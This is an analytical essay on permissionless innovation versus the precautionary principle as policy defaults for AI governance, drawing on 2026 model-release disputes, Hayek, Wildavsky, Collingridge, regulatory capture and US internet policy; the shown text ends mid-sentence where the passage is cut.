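# Permissionless Innovation and the Precautionary Principle as Defaults for AI Governance

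## What a policy default decides

In technology regulation, a policy default is the rule that governs an activity while the evidence about its harm is unsettled. Governments need a default because they usually have to decide about a technology before anyone can show whether it is safe. Two defaults dominate the debate over artificial intelligence (AI). Permissionless innovation lets people build and use new technologies unless someone makes a compelling case that serious harm will follow. The precautionary principle is a family of rules, some mild and some severe, under which scientific uncertainty does not excuse inaction against serious possible harm.

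The United States faced such a decision in June 2026. OpenAI had finished GPT-5.6 Sol, a general-purpose model that was good at writing software and finding security flaws in it. According to AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026), OpenAI held that Sol was better at helping people find and repair flaws than at carrying out attacks, and that it stayed below the company's own risk threshold. OpenAI also conceded that unforeseen risks might appear once people combined the model with other tools. The Trump administration asked the company to hold the model back. On June 26, OpenAI opened Sol to roughly 20 customers approved by the administration. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the model, as Quartz (2026) reported, and OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer questions. OpenAI began the general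 release on July 9, after the administration approved it.

Days after Anthropic unveiled two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the Commerce Department used export controls to bar all foreign nationals from using them, including those living in the United States. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic then had to disable both models for everyone. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig, the government was worried about a possible "jailbreak", a way around the safeguards that limit Fable's use for certain cybersecurity tasks. Anthropic called the problem narrow and said it had received no detailed written support for the government's position. Alex Stamos, a cybersecurity expert at Stanford, told reporters that almost nobody in the industry saw a factual basis for the order. Informed people disagreed, but someone still had to decide what customers could use in the meantime.

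### Burden, standard and the meantime

Any policy default decides who must produce the evidence (the burden of proof), how strong that evidence must be (the standard of proof), and what the developer may do until the evidence is available.

US policy was formally permissive about the burden of proof. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order of June 2, 2026, set up a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The order also disclaimed any authority for a mandatory licence, so a developer who declined to take part did not have to prove anything to the government. But the handling of Sol went beyond that framework, as Quartz noted. OpenAI had to resolve the reviewers' concerns before it could sell the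 model widely, which shifted the burden to the developer without legislation.

The burden of proof matters because evidence costs money and the developer holds most of it, including the model, the training records and the staff who built the system. A government that must prove danger first has to get access to this evidence, while a developer that must prove safety can start from its own files. The usual way to prove safety is a safety case, which *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) describes as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough to deploy in a given context. Aviation and nuclear power already use safety cases, and a few AI developers have written them for partial or specific risks. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), some researchers want broader safety cases, in which developers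 argue that the probability of the system causing a catastrophe stays below an acceptable level for as long as it is deployed.

The effect of the burden of proof depends on the standard of proof. Suppose the best reading of the evidence puts the chance of serious harm from a model at 10 percent. If the government must show that harm is more likely than not, it fails, and the model is released. If the developer must instead show that safety is more likely than not, it succeeds, since the chance of safety is 90 percent, and the model is still released. Raising the developer's standard to 99 percent would block the release. But the government could also block it while carrying the burden itself, if the law let it act on any chance of harm of 5 percent or more.

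If the government must show a probability of harm of at least *s* before it can stop a model, the rule stops exactly the same models as one that requires the developer to show a probability of safety greater than 1 − *s*. Slogans tend to leave out this threshold. The R Street Institute's *Getting AI Innovation Culture Right*, which argues for the permissive approach, describes the choice as one between treating algorithms as "guilty until proven innocent" and "innocent until proven guilty". These phrases identify who has to prove something, but not how much proof is enough. A rule that presumes innocence can still be restrictive if the government has to show only a small probability of harm.

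The burden of proof still has its own effect when nobody has produced usable evidence, because whoever bears it then loses. This is common with new models. The standard itself may also be unclear. The June executive order, for example, told federal agencies to set the threshold for its most closely watched category of models through a classified benchmarking process.

A policy default also decides what happens before reviewers reach a verdict. For 13 days, only a list of about 20 customers had access to Sol. Fable 5 was unavailable for at least two weeks. OpenAI said of the review that "this kind of government access process" should not become "the long-term default", and complained that it held back the best tools. Two weeks is a short delay compared with drug approval. But if a review took many months, a newer model might replace the one under review before anyone reached a verdict, so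 the interim rule could in effect become the final one.

A policy default determines what happens if the regulator does nothing. An AI model stays unreleased if the law requires a licence, but the developer can release it if officials only have a power to block. Senate negotiators were working on a power to block in September 2026. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), relaying Reuters, reports that the draft would let the government stop the release of certain advanced models that it judged unsafe, and that the company could challenge the decision in federal court. Developers would therefore still be free to release models by default. The strength of the power would depend on details the negotiators had not published, including whether the block stays in force during the lawsuit, which side must persuade the judge, and how far the judge must defer to the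 agency. If the block stays in force and the judge defers, a developer whose model has attracted official attention would be close to needing a licence.

Where no statute settles these points, officials decide them case by case. Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress, objected to the June restrictions on that ground. "No law. No process. No oversight," she said in a statement that AsiaOne carried. Supporters of either default could share this complaint, since people may want to know in advance who has to prove what whether they favor tighter or looser control of new models.

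### Two ways to be wrong

A new model will either cause serious harm or not, and the law will either restrict it or allow it. That gives four outcomes.

| | The law restricts the model | The law allows the model |
|---|---|---|
| **The model would cause serious harm** | Society avoids the harm | Mistaken permission |
| **The model would be safe** | Mistaken restriction | Society gets the benefits |

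In statistical terms, restricting a safe AI model is a false positive, or type I error, and permitting a harmful one is a false negative, or type II error. No default eliminates both errors while the evidence is poor. A regulator who demands more proof of safety will block more harmful models but also more safe ones. Better tests can reduce both errors, but a default applies before those tests exist.

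Harm from wrongly releasing a technology is easier to trace than harm from wrongly withholding it. If criminals use a newly released model to break into a hospital's computers and shut down its operating theatres, reporters can interview the patients and lawyers can sue on their behalf. If the government withholds the same model, and a hospital suffers a break-in through a flaw the model would have found in time, the patients are just as badly off. But nobody will connect their injuries to the decision to withhold, because the connection depends on something that did not happen. Adam Thierer, an American policy analyst and the best-known advocate of permissionless innovation, makes this point in the Technology Liberation Front's *The Proper Governance Default for AI* (2022), borrowing a phrase from the astronomer Martin Rees, "the hidden cost of saying no".

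Another reason for the difference is that a model in wide use produces a record of what it does, good and bad, which can help reveal that permitting it was a mistake. A model kept in a laboratory produces much less of a record. If Sol was as safe as OpenAI thought, restricting access for 13 days was a small mistake, but those 13 days could not show how the model would behave when the general public used it.

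The developer is a highly visible victim of a mistaken restriction, with a press office and lobbyists; OpenAI objected to the review process on the day it began. Its customers, and the people those customers would have helped, are much harder to see. Mistaken permissions don't always produce identifiable victims either. A hospital that suffers a break-in may never learn whether the attackers used an AI model, let alone which one. Counting complaints is therefore a poor way to find out which mistake a government makes more often.

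### What a default leaves open

A default is one part of a legal regime, though people on both sides often write as if it were the whole. The rest consists of ex ante rules, which apply before an activity starts (approval, compulsory testing), and ex post rules, which apply after harm (lawsuits, recalls, fines).

Permissionless innovation relies heavily on ex post rules. Thierer's list in the 2022 essay includes tort claims, class actions, contract law, the recall powers of regulatory agencies and consumer protection law. In an earlier essay for the Technology Liberation Front (2017), Thierer wrote that advocates of permissionless innovation do not equate it with anarchy and rarely call for abolishing any law or agency, and that many of them mean little more than that innovators should have some breathing room. Thierer also accepts precaution as the right default for a few technologies, including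 autonomous weapons. The position is therefore not a call for lawlessness, though it is fair to ask how much protection the remaining law gives when the harm is too large for any company to pay for.

A precautionary rule can restrict a technology without banning it. The restrictions on Sol were precautionary because officials acted before anyone had shown harm, and they consisted of a short customer list and a round of tests. Mythos 5 came back in June for a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers, who had an obvious use for a tool that finds security flaws. A precautionary rule can also require monitoring or a slower rollout.

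Real regimes mix these elements. California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws for the most capable models, and AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes them as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Developers can meet these standing duties without asking anyone's permission to release a model. At the federal level, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, 2026. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes the accord as a set of voluntary commitments, and *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarizes its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The official federal default in late 2026 was thus permission, but the export-control directive against Anthropic showed how much the government could still restrict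 under older laws. That directive was neither clearly ex ante nor clearly ex post, since it came after the models were released but before anyone had shown that they had done harm.

### Research, training, release and use

A default on whether a model may go ahead can apply at different stages of the model's life. The June executive order distinguishes some of these stages in ruling out any reading of it as authority for compulsory permits for the "development, publication, release, or distribution" of new models. A simpler division is research, training, release and use, and a government can sensibly choose a different default for each.

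Research covers ideas and small experiments. Thousands of people do it cheaply, so a permit system would be hard to enforce and would restrict a lot of harmless work. In training, a developer runs vast amounts of data through specialised computers to produce the model. Few organisations can afford to do this at the largest scale, so a restriction is easier to enforce. But nobody can test a model that does not yet exist, so whichever side bears the burden of proof will struggle to meet it. At release, outsiders can examine the model, as the Commerce Department's testers examined Sol. Once the model is in use, the law can deal with a particular act by a particular person. The same executive order directs federal prosecutors to prioritise cases against people who use AI to break into computers, which prosecutors can do without deciding whether the model itself is dangerous.

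It is difficult to leave everything to the stage of use because AI is a general-purpose technology. Like electricity, it has applications across the whole economy, including many that its makers did not foresee. A regulator can approve a drug for a named disease, but a general-purpose model has no set list of uses, and the skill that lets it repair a security flaw also helps it exploit one. The rows of the table above are therefore a simplification, since the same model can be safe with one user and harmful with another, and a decision to release it affects both uses.

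The uncertainty is greatest for a frontier model, a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability of its time, because nobody has experience with anything stronger. Today's frontier model will soon be an ordinary one with a record of use, and the default that made sense at its launch may no longer fit.

The form of release also affects what a government can do later. Anthropic was able to disable Fable 5 because the model ran on computers under its control and customers reached it over the internet. Other developers publish open weights, which means they put the model's parameters, the numbers that training produces, online for anyone to download. They cannot recall those copies. If a government finds a danger a month after release, it can order a hosted model offline, but with open weights it can only pursue the people who misuse their copies, if it can find them. Allowing publication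 therefore settles much of what the law could otherwise have decided once the model was in use. A regulator might reasonably let a company offer a model as a hosted service but ask for stronger evidence before the company publishes the same model's weights.

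## The classical-liberal case: dispersed knowledge and captured regulators

The main theoretical case for allowing innovation by default comes from classical liberals, who want people to be free under general laws and distrust officials with wide discretion. Their argument about knowledge is that regulators cannot learn enough to judge in advance which technologies are worth trying. Their argument about incentives is that even if regulators could, the firms they regulate would tend to sway their decisions. Either argument could fail while the other holds, so each needs its own test.

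### Hayek on knowledge

Friedrich Hayek, an Austrian-British economist, developed the knowledge argument against people who wanted governments to plan whole economies. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, Hayek (1945) began with an imaginary planner who knows everyone's preferences and every available resource. For that planner, finding the best use of resources is a matter of logic, and economists had already worked out the mathematics. Real societies have a different problem, because nobody has all this information. It is scattered among separate people in pieces that are often incomplete and contradictory.

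Hayek granted that a panel of well-chosen experts might hold the best scientific knowledge available, although someone would still have to choose the experts. But he thought scientific knowledge was only a small part of what an economy uses. The rest is knowledge of "the particular circumstances of time and place". A shipper makes a living by knowing which steamers are about to sail half empty, and an estate agent by knowing about short-lived opportunities.

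A central office might be able to collect such facts if they stayed the same for years, but they change daily. Statistics also leave them out, because a statistician has to lump together things that differ in location or quality, and those differences may be what matters for the decision. Hayek concluded that the "man on the spot" should make the decision.

That person still needs to know something about the rest of the economy, and prices supply that information. Suppose tin becomes scarcer because a mine has closed or somebody has found a new use for it. Its price rises, so thousands of manufacturers use less tin or switch to substitutes, and the makers of the substitutes adjust in turn. Hardly any of these firms know why tin became scarcer. Officials who had to approve each adjustment, however clever, would decide more slowly and with less information than the manufacturers.

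In the 1945 essay, the useful knowledge already exists and the difficulty is putting it to use. *Competition as a Discovery Procedure* (Hayek 2002), the English translation of a 1968 lecture, is about facts that nobody knows yet. A race would be pointless if everyone knew the winner beforehand, and firms likewise compete because nobody knows which products people will want or who can make them most cheaply. Much of the relevant skill is an ability to notice opportunities, which people could not write down for a government agency. Hayek added, while discussing poorer countries, that the discovery process fails if a majority can stop the few from experimenting, an argument close to the modern case for permissionless innovation.

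Hayek admitted that nobody can test the discovery argument in the cases that matter, because if we don't know what there was to discover, we can't measure how much of it competition missed. The best available evidence is that societies which rely on competition have done better than others, which Hayek thought was clear from history. Witt (2013), in *Competition as an Ambiguous Discovery Procedure*, starts from the same premise and concludes that if the consequences of innovation are inherently unpredictable, nobody can assume that they will be good. For example, competition could also lead firms to discover better tools for breaking into computers.

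### From planning to regulation

A safety regulator has a much narrower job than a central planner. It can require a carmaker to install working brakes without telling it how many cars to build. An argument against central planning therefore needs a further step before it applies to safety regulation.

In *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), Dickinson, a law professor at the University of Nebraska, asks what legislators would have to know to write the best possible law on self-driving cars. They would need technical knowledge of cameras, radar, lidar (which measures distance with laser light) and the software that makes the driving decisions. They would also need to know how people in each community treat traffic rules, how much risk each person will accept, how each would trade convenience against safety, and how local roads and weather affect the cars. Legislators might get the technical knowledge,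 though they would probably depend on the industry for it. Dickinson holds that they could not get the local and personal knowledge, even in principle.

Dickinson argues that even with plenty of data and a good AI model, a government could not predict what each community wants, because some of the knowledge does not exist until somebody makes a choice. When someone buys fire insurance for a new home, for example, the right amount of cover depends on how the house is built, how fast the local fire department responds and how the buyer feels about risk. Not even the buyer knows the answer until the moment of decision, so a computer has no preference to collect before then.

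This argument is good on preferences but much weaker on hazards. Whether a self-driving car mistakes a pushchair for a shadow at dusk is a fact about the car that engineers can test before anyone forms a preference, and better AI may well improve the tests. Pedestrians also differ from homeowners, who pick a policy and live with the result. A pedestrian never bargained with the carmaker, so no purchase reveals how much risk the pedestrian would accept.

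Dickinson's standard is also very high. Hardly any law is the best possible one, and leaving a technology alone may not be the best possible policy either. Dickinson elsewhere warns against the "Nirvana Fallacy", the economist Harold Demsetz's name for comparing an imperfect present with an unattainable ideal. That warning applies here too, because a regulator who cannot find the best rule may still find one that is better than none.

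Dickinson doubts that legislators can write wise laws on generative AI, given that researchers still disagree, after at least a century of interest, about whether moderate drinking is good or bad for health. But legislators didn't have to settle that question before they banned drunk driving. They only needed to know that drunk drivers kill people. The argument is stronger where a law has to weigh one diffuse effect against another. For example, some states restrict deepfakes, realistic fake recordings made with AI, in political advertising. Dickinson says no one knows whether protecting voters from deception matters more than the political parody that people don't make for fear of a lawsuit, and that seems right.

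### The rules Hayek accepted

In *The Road to Serfdom*, Hayek (1944) distinguished regulation from economic planning. He accepted bans on certain poisonous substances, limits on working hours and sanitary rules as fully compatible with competition, provided that they bound all producers equally and were not an indirect way of controlling prices or quantities. For him, the only question about such a rule was whether its advantages outweighed its disadvantages.

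In *The Constitution of Liberty* (1960), Hayek applied the same test to a health ban on phosphorus matches, but added a strong presumption against such rules. He thought people almost always underestimate their cost and can never fully count the new developments they prevent. Writing about state control of pensions and medical care, he warned that making today's best knowledge compulsory may be the surest way to stop new knowledge from emerging. A law requiring every AI developer to use the safety methods of 2026 could have the same effect.

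Hayek even accepted licences in some trades, such as selling poisons or firearms, provided that anyone who met the published conditions had a right to the licence and could enforce it in an independent court. He rejected, on principle, official discretion over who may supply a good, at what price or in what quantity.

By this standard, a statute requiring every developer of a sufficiently capable model to pass a published safety test would be legitimate in form, even if it were unwise. The handling of GPT-5.6 Sol would fail, because no statute set conditions under which OpenAI would have been entitled to sell beyond the approved list. Hayek therefore supports permissionless innovation less than its advocates sometimes claim. He presumes against restriction and firmly objects to case-by-case favours, but a general rule can overcome the presumption if its benefits are large enough.

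In *The Freedom of the Prices*, Makovi describes a dispute over whether Hayek wrote *The Road to Serfdom* against command socialism alone or also against the interventions of the welfare state. Makovi connects Hayek's idea of the rule of law to his theory of prices, and thinks it has implications for modern command-and-control regulation.

### How well frontier AI fits the argument

Hayek argues that the person on the spot should decide because that person knows more. With AI, who knows more depends on the risk. A hospital that uses a model to draft letters to patients will soon learn how often the letters contain mistakes, and sooner than any ministry would. But the hospital cannot see how often criminals use the same model against other hospitals. The developer sees more because it can monitor activity on its own computers, but not on its rivals'. If a harm is rare, or appears only when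 thousands of organisations rely on the same model, the people on the spot may not know about it.

A classical liberal can rightly reply that the developer's ignorance does not mean the regulator knows more, and this is a good reason to doubt officials who claim to foresee such harms. But a public body can at least combine scattered information, for example by collecting incident reports from every developer. Hayek considered surveying, land registration and statistics proper government services, and an incident-reporting duty that applied equally to all developers would be the kind of general rule he accepted.

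Another difficulty is that prices leave out any damage the seller does not pay for. Hayek made this point in *The Road to Serfdom*, using factory smoke and noise as examples, and concluded that direct regulation must replace prices in such cases. Suppose a company would earn $50 million by releasing a model with a 1 in 1,000 chance of doing $100 billion of damage to people other than its customers. The expected damage is $100 million, twice the profit. But if the company could pay no more than $10 billion before going bankrupt, its own expected loss is only $10 million, so it still expects to profit from the release.

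The usual classical-liberal answer is to make the company pay for the damage it causes, through the courts and compulsory insurance if necessary, so that its prices reflect the danger. That works until the damage exceeds what the company and its insurers can pay. Hayek also cautioned that the failure of prices in one area is no reason to suppress competition where it works. For instance, the danger that a model might help someone build a weapon would not justify making officials approve its use in accounting.

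The knowledge a regulator most needs about a frontier model is also less dispersed than the knowledge in Hayek's examples, because the few companies that train such models hold most of it. The government could question OpenAI's technical staff about Sol, but it could not have questioned every tin user in Hayek's example. Much of what the staff knew was also scientific knowledge, and Hayek was willing to trust experts on that.

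But knowledge of how people use the models remains dispersed and changes fast. Dickinson cites Maureen Ohlhausen, a former US Federal Trade Commissioner, who warned that what regulators learn about an evolving industry can quickly become outdated. An agency might establish that a model can find flaws in hospital software and still have little idea what a million customers will do with it. The knowledge argument is therefore much stronger against officials who want to decide which uses of AI are worthwhile than against those who want to test a model for a particular dangerous ability.

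### Safety by trial and error

The American political scientist Aaron Wildavsky applied similar reasoning to safety in *Searching for Safety* (1988), arguing that taking risks makes life safer. The book contrasts anticipation, in which a central authority tries to predict and prevent dangers, with resilience, in which people try things, make mistakes and get better at recovering from them.

Wildavsky called the cautious approach "trial without error", meaning that nobody may try anything until they know it will do no harm. In *Hazards, Risks, and Enterprise* (1990), a review of Wildavsky's book, the sociologist James Short reports that he rejected this approach because the same acts and objects bring both safety and harm, so banning a risky technology also blocks whatever safety it would have brought. Policy should therefore seek the greatest net benefit rather than the absence of harm. Wildavsky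 also proposed a "rule of sacrifice", under which a system stays stable as a whole only if its parts take risks. If every firm is protected from failure, nobody learns which practices fail, and the economy will cope badly with the next shock.

People often don't know what will hurt them. *Risks in the Modern World*, a summary of Wildavsky's ideas from the free-market Competitive Enterprise Institute, argues that if many or most serious risks are surprises, it makes more sense to improve our ability to withstand disasters in general, partly by getting richer, than to guard against a list of specific ones.

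Short reports that Wildavsky preferred anticipation when people can predict a change well and know what to do about it. If they have only one of these advantages, he still favoured more resilience, because the precautions might do more harm than good. But trial and error works only if someone survives the error and can use the lesson. The rule of sacrifice lets parts fail for the good of the whole, so it offers no help if the whole fails.

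Wildavsky had seen this a decade earlier. In *The Prophylactic Presidency*, Wildavsky and Weiner (1978) imagined a society that believes its position is so precarious that the slightest error could spread through the system and cause a catastrophe. They wrote that such a society would need to anticipate the difficulties from which it could not recover. This is in tension with the advice in the later book when people face a danger that they understand poorly and could not survive. Their poor understanding is a reason to rely on resilience, but they cannot rely on it if they would not survive. Much of the disagreement about extreme risks from AI is over whether any of them are of this kind, and economists have built formal models of when waiting is worthwhile in such a case.

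The errors also have to be reasonably independent. Short notes that backup systems make a network safer only if they keep working when the part they back up fails. If a hundred banks each try a different fraud detector and one detector fails, the other ninety-nine banks learn something and lose little. But a single flaw can hit all hundred on the same day if they use the same AI model.

Short also doubted Wildavsky's argument that the safety benefits of new things must outweigh their dangers because society keeps getting safer despite a steady flow of new hazards. He replied that many "new" hazards are old ones that scientists have only recently discovered, and that people are healthier partly because governments monitored public health, which is a form of anticipation. He also objected that Wildavsky added up benefits and harms across society and paid little attention to who got which, when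 someone injured by another person's experiment may take little comfort from the knowledge it produced.

### The Collingridge dilemma

Learning from error helps only if people can still act on what they learn. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, explained why this can be difficult. Early in a technology's life, society could change it easily but does not know what its effects will be. By the time the effects are clear, so many people depend on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. Writers on technology policy call this the Collingridge dilemma. For example, a city could have restricted cars easily in 1905, when few people foresaw commuter suburbs. Fifty years later, everyone could see the suburbs, but their residents needed cars to get to work.

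Hayek and Collingridge agree that regulators who act early lack knowledge. Hayek concluded that people should be free to find things out for themselves. Collingridge warned that this takes time, during which society may become less able to act on what it learns. The case for permission by default must therefore also assume that society will still be able to correct its mistakes when it notices them. For open-weight models, this assumption is doubtful from the day they are released. A company can switch off a hosted model, but doing so will cause harm if hospitals have reorganised their work around it.

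Classical liberals have a good reply, because laws become entrenched too. Dickinson points out that a statute written for a particular technology often outlives the conditions it was written for and is hard to repeal. Legislators who turn an early guess into a binding rule may find that "Error becomes law." An early restriction could therefore suffer from both problems in the dilemma, since legislators know little when they write it and their successors struggle to undo it.

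How serious this is depends on how legislators design the restriction. Collingridge advised choosing options that are easy to correct, and this advice applies to laws as well as technologies. A restriction that expires after a year unless legislators renew it is easier to correct than a permanent one, as a release to a thousand users is compared with a release to everyone.

### Who controls the regulator

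Even if a regulator knew everything about AI, the companies it oversees would still have strong reasons to influence its decisions, and the public would have weak reasons to resist them. The American economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries as a rule acquire the regulation they live under and that it operates mainly for their benefit. Economists call this regulatory capture. The idea is part of public choice theory, which assumes that politicians and officials respond to incentives like everyone else.

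Dickinson takes this mechanism from Stigler and the economist Mancur Olson. Suppose, for example, that a licensing rule would bring one large company $100 million a year by keeping rivals out, and would cost 100 million consumers $2 each in higher prices. The public loses twice as much as the company gains. But the company will hire lobbyists, while few consumers will spend an afternoon fighting over $2.

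The power to grant or refuse permission is especially attractive to established firms because it can exclude newcomers. *The Road to Serfdom* noted that would-be monopolists regularly seek the state's help and often get it. Compliance costs may exclude newcomers even when officials are unbiased. A company with $10 billion in revenue will barely notice a compulsory evaluation that costs $5 million, but the same bill would ruin a start-up with $6 million in the bank. Regulators also rely on the industry for expertise, and Dickinson argues that dominant firms use this reliance to present their internal practices as "best practices", which competitors with different technology may struggle to follow.

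Dickinson's main example is the California Consumer Privacy Act of 2018. A wealthy property developer had funded a ballot initiative for strong privacy protections, and legislators rushed the act through to preempt it. They relied partly on language and guidance from lobbyists and industry insiders, who softened the requirements. In its impact assessment, the state said that small firms were likely to bear a disproportionate share of the compliance costs. When a new agency took over enforcement, large technology companies commented on its proposed rules, funded white papers and hired former officials.

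The case supports the theory, but not quite as an opponent of regulation would want, because the industry influenced the act mostly by weakening it. Capture can therefore push policy towards permission as well as licensing, and companies have the same reasons to lobby over liability rules as over licences. Dickinson also acknowledges that the act meaningfully expanded users' rights and prompted other jurisdictions to consider similar laws. This is hard to reconcile with Dickinson's conclusion that the only alternative to the status quo is whatever Google might want the law to be.

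If a few companies hold most of the relevant knowledge about frontier AI, a regulator can find it more easily than Hayek's planner could, which weakens the argument from dispersed knowledge. But the regulator then depends on those companies for nearly everything it knows, which makes capture more likely. Staff who can test models themselves would reduce this dependence. Published criteria that a court can apply would also make capture less likely, since a company gains less from befriending an official who has little discretion.

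### Concentrated power under either default

Advocates of permissionless innovation often present it as the default that spreads power, since anyone may build without asking. That legal freedom spreads power less in the case of frontier models, because few organisations can afford the computers needed to build them. If three or four companies decide what the most capable models will do and who may use them, they are making plans for many other people.

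Hayek would not have called this arrangement a free market. His 1945 essay describes delegating planning to organised industries, which it equates with monopoly, as a halfway house between central planning and competition that few people like when they see it. In *The Road to Serfdom*, he thought that leaving industries to independent monopolies would be in many respects worse than central direction, and would end either in a return to competition or in ever more detailed state control.

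Hayek also thought that technology seldom made monopoly necessary. He cited a US government inquiry, published in 1941, which found little evidence that the efficiency of large-scale production explained the disappearance of competition, and he put much of the blame on tariffs, cartels and other deliberate policies. Frontier AI may be a harder case, because a developer pays for training before it has any customers and can then spread the cost over any number of users. The company with the most users therefore has an advantage that doesn't depend on government policy. If that advantage is decisive, permission by default will leave the leading companies dominant without producing the competition that was supposed to justify it.

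A licensing system would not obviously spread power any better. It would add a legal barrier to the financial one, and it would let officials decide who gets the best tools, as they briefly did with Sol. An administration could use that power to reward its friends. Companies that already had licences might come to like the arrangement, and they and the government would then be on the same side against the public.

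Some remedies are compatible with either default. Competition law can stop the leading companies from buying their rivals or tying up the supply of computers. Legislators can also apply the most expensive requirements only to the largest developers, so that start-ups don't have to pay for the $5 million evaluation. But someone then has to set the size threshold, and companies close to it will lobby over where it is set.

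## Internet policy as the model for permissionless innovation

The commercial internet is the standard example of permission by default. In the 1990s the United States let people launch online services without a licence, and within twenty years American companies ran most of the world's largest ones. Advocates of permissionless innovation want to repeat this with AI, and the Trump administration has built much of its AI policy on the same idea. How well the example supports their case depends on what the internet's rules were and how much those rules contributed to the American companies' success.

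### Permission from the network's owner

Until 1968, Americans who wanted to attach their own device to the telephone network generally needed the consent of AT&T, which ran most of it. The internet's designers removed the need for such consent. The network carries packets of data from one address to another regardless of their purpose, and leaves other processing to the computers at either end. Anyone can therefore write software for a new service and put it online without altering the network. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes the internet's technical standards, gives Facebook as an example in *Permissionless innovation* (2013). Facebook's founders started without applying for a permit, building a new network or negotiating with another company.

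Vint Cerf, who designed the internet's basic protocols with Bob Kahn in the 1970s, made the phrase "permissionless innovation" well known. CircleID (2014) credits Cerf with coining it, though Thierer could not establish who used it first. In 2009 Cerf, by then at Google, used it to argue for net neutrality, the principle that internet service providers should treat all traffic alike. *Permissionless innovation does not mean "no contracts required"* (Manne, 2014) quotes Cerf as saying that many successful companies had launched without having to "negotiate special arrangements with Internet Service Providers". Cerf was worried that innovators would need permission from private companies, and he wanted a government rule to make it unnecessary.

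Manne objected that "permissionless innovation" should refer only to permission from the government, since nobody complains about needing a landlord's permission to rent space. After learning that Cerf had coined the phrase, Manne added a note accepting that the government-only version was the "bastardized" one, but called the original idea wrong. Verizon, which owns networks, also uses the phrase against regulators in *Permissionless innovation on the internet*, and argues that software developers should not be the only ones to enjoy such freedom. Cerf and Verizon could therefore both appeal to permissionless innovation while disagreeing about net neutrality.

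The same ambiguity affects AI. A start-up whose product runs on OpenAI's hosted model may need no government licence, but OpenAI can raise prices or cut off the start-up's access. The start-up has permissionless innovation in Verizon's sense but not in Cerf's. Open weights come closer to what Cerf described, because a developer who has downloaded a model can keep running it without the maker's help.

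### Permission from the law

The legal side of the American model began with two defamation cases. In 1991 a federal court in New York held that CompuServe, an early online service, was not liable for a defamatory newsletter it carried, because it had not reviewed the contents. In 1995 a New York state court held that its competitor Prodigy could be liable for a user's post, partly because Prodigy screened posts. Screening could therefore put a company in a worse legal position.

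Congress responded in 1996 with Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act. Its main provision says that nobody may treat an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. A second provision protects services that remove objectionable material in good faith. The law has exceptions, including for federal criminal law and intellectual property, and Congress added one for sex trafficking in 2018. A federal appeals court read the main provision broadly in 1997, in *Zeran v. America Online*. An anonymous user had posted advertisements for T-shirts joking about the Oklahoma City bombing and listed Kenneth Zeran's phone number. Zeran received death threats and asked the company to take the posts down. The court held that Section 230 barred his lawsuit even though he had notified the company about the posts.

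The same year, the Clinton administration published its *Framework for Global Electronic Commerce*, a policy statement with no legal force. Its first two principles were that the private sector should lead and that governments should avoid undue restrictions on electronic commerce. Where government had to be involved, it should support a "predictable, minimalist, consistent and simple" legal environment. This left room for contract law, action against fraud and copyright protection. In 1998 Congress also passed a law requiring websites to get parental consent before collecting personal data from children under 13. Hardly any of the laws that applied to the internet in the 1990s required a new service to prove anything before it opened.

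### From internet policy to a general doctrine

In *Permissionless Innovation* (2014, expanded 2016), Thierer turned this history into a rule for all new technology. The book applies the internet's default to driverless cars, commercial drones, 3D printing and other physical technologies. Its main question is whether innovators must "seek the blessing of public officials" before developing and deploying their inventions.

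In remarks for the Technology Liberation Front in 2017, Thierer set out five claims behind the doctrine:

- Technological innovation is the most important single determinant of long-term human well-being.
- People learn a great deal from repeated trial and error.
- Restrictions on innovation should be a last resort.
- Policy should respond to evidence of concrete potential harm and not to fear of worst-case hypotheticals.
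- Where some intervention is necessary, flexible responses after the event are almost always better than rigid controls imposed in advance.

The fourth claim matters most in arguments about AI, and it is also the least precise. Suppose a laboratory test shows that a model can find an unknown flaw in hospital software, but nobody has yet used it to attack a hospital. The doctrine leaves unclear whether the test result is evidence of concrete potential harm or only a worst-case hypothetical. Thierer conceded in the same remarks that neither side of the debate had a widely shared definition of technological harm.

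Thierer also predicted that governance would rely largely on "soft law", codes of conduct and agreed best practices that courts don't enforce. The Obama administration had already used soft law for driverless cars, drones and facial recognition, and the White House Accord of September 2026 takes the same approach. Thierer admitted that people on both sides doubt how transparent and enforceable soft law is.

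The philosopher Max More had proposed a similar doctrine, the proactionary principle, in 2004 as a direct answer to the precautionary principle. It also puts the burden of proof on those who want to restrict a technology, but it is more specific than Thierer's doctrine about how to decide. Under More's principle, decision-makers should count the benefits a restriction would forgo as well as the harms it would prevent, treat technological risks on the same basis as natural ones, and deal with known threats before hypothetical ones. Any restriction should be proportionate to the probability and size of the harm. This makes the principle less permissive than its name suggests, because a small probability of an enormous harm could justify a strict measure.

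### Did the policy cause American success?

Mohamed Moutii, writing for Econlib in 2023, gives the usual evidence for permissionless innovation, citing the Boston Consulting Group's annual list of the world's most innovative companies. Seven of the top ten companies were American in 2013, as were 16 of the top 25 in 2023. European digital companies were missing from the 2013 list and rare on the 2023 list. Moutii credits the Clinton administration's policy for the American result and blames the precautionary principle for Europe's.

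The list doesn't show why American companies did well. China also increased its share between 2013 and 2023, even though its government licenses online publishers and censors what they carry. Japan's and South Korea's shares fell in the same period. The Chinese government kept out many American rivals, which helps explain China's success, but that success is still hard to reconcile with the view that light regulation decides who wins.

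The legal contrast with Europe was also smaller in the early years than it is now. A European Union directive from 2000 protected companies from liability for content they hosted for others, as long as they did not know it was illegal or removed it promptly once they did. European data protection law was stricter than American law from the 1990s. But the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which advocates often cite as the typical European burden, applied only from 2018, almost twenty years after Google was founded.

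Several other differences could explain the gap:

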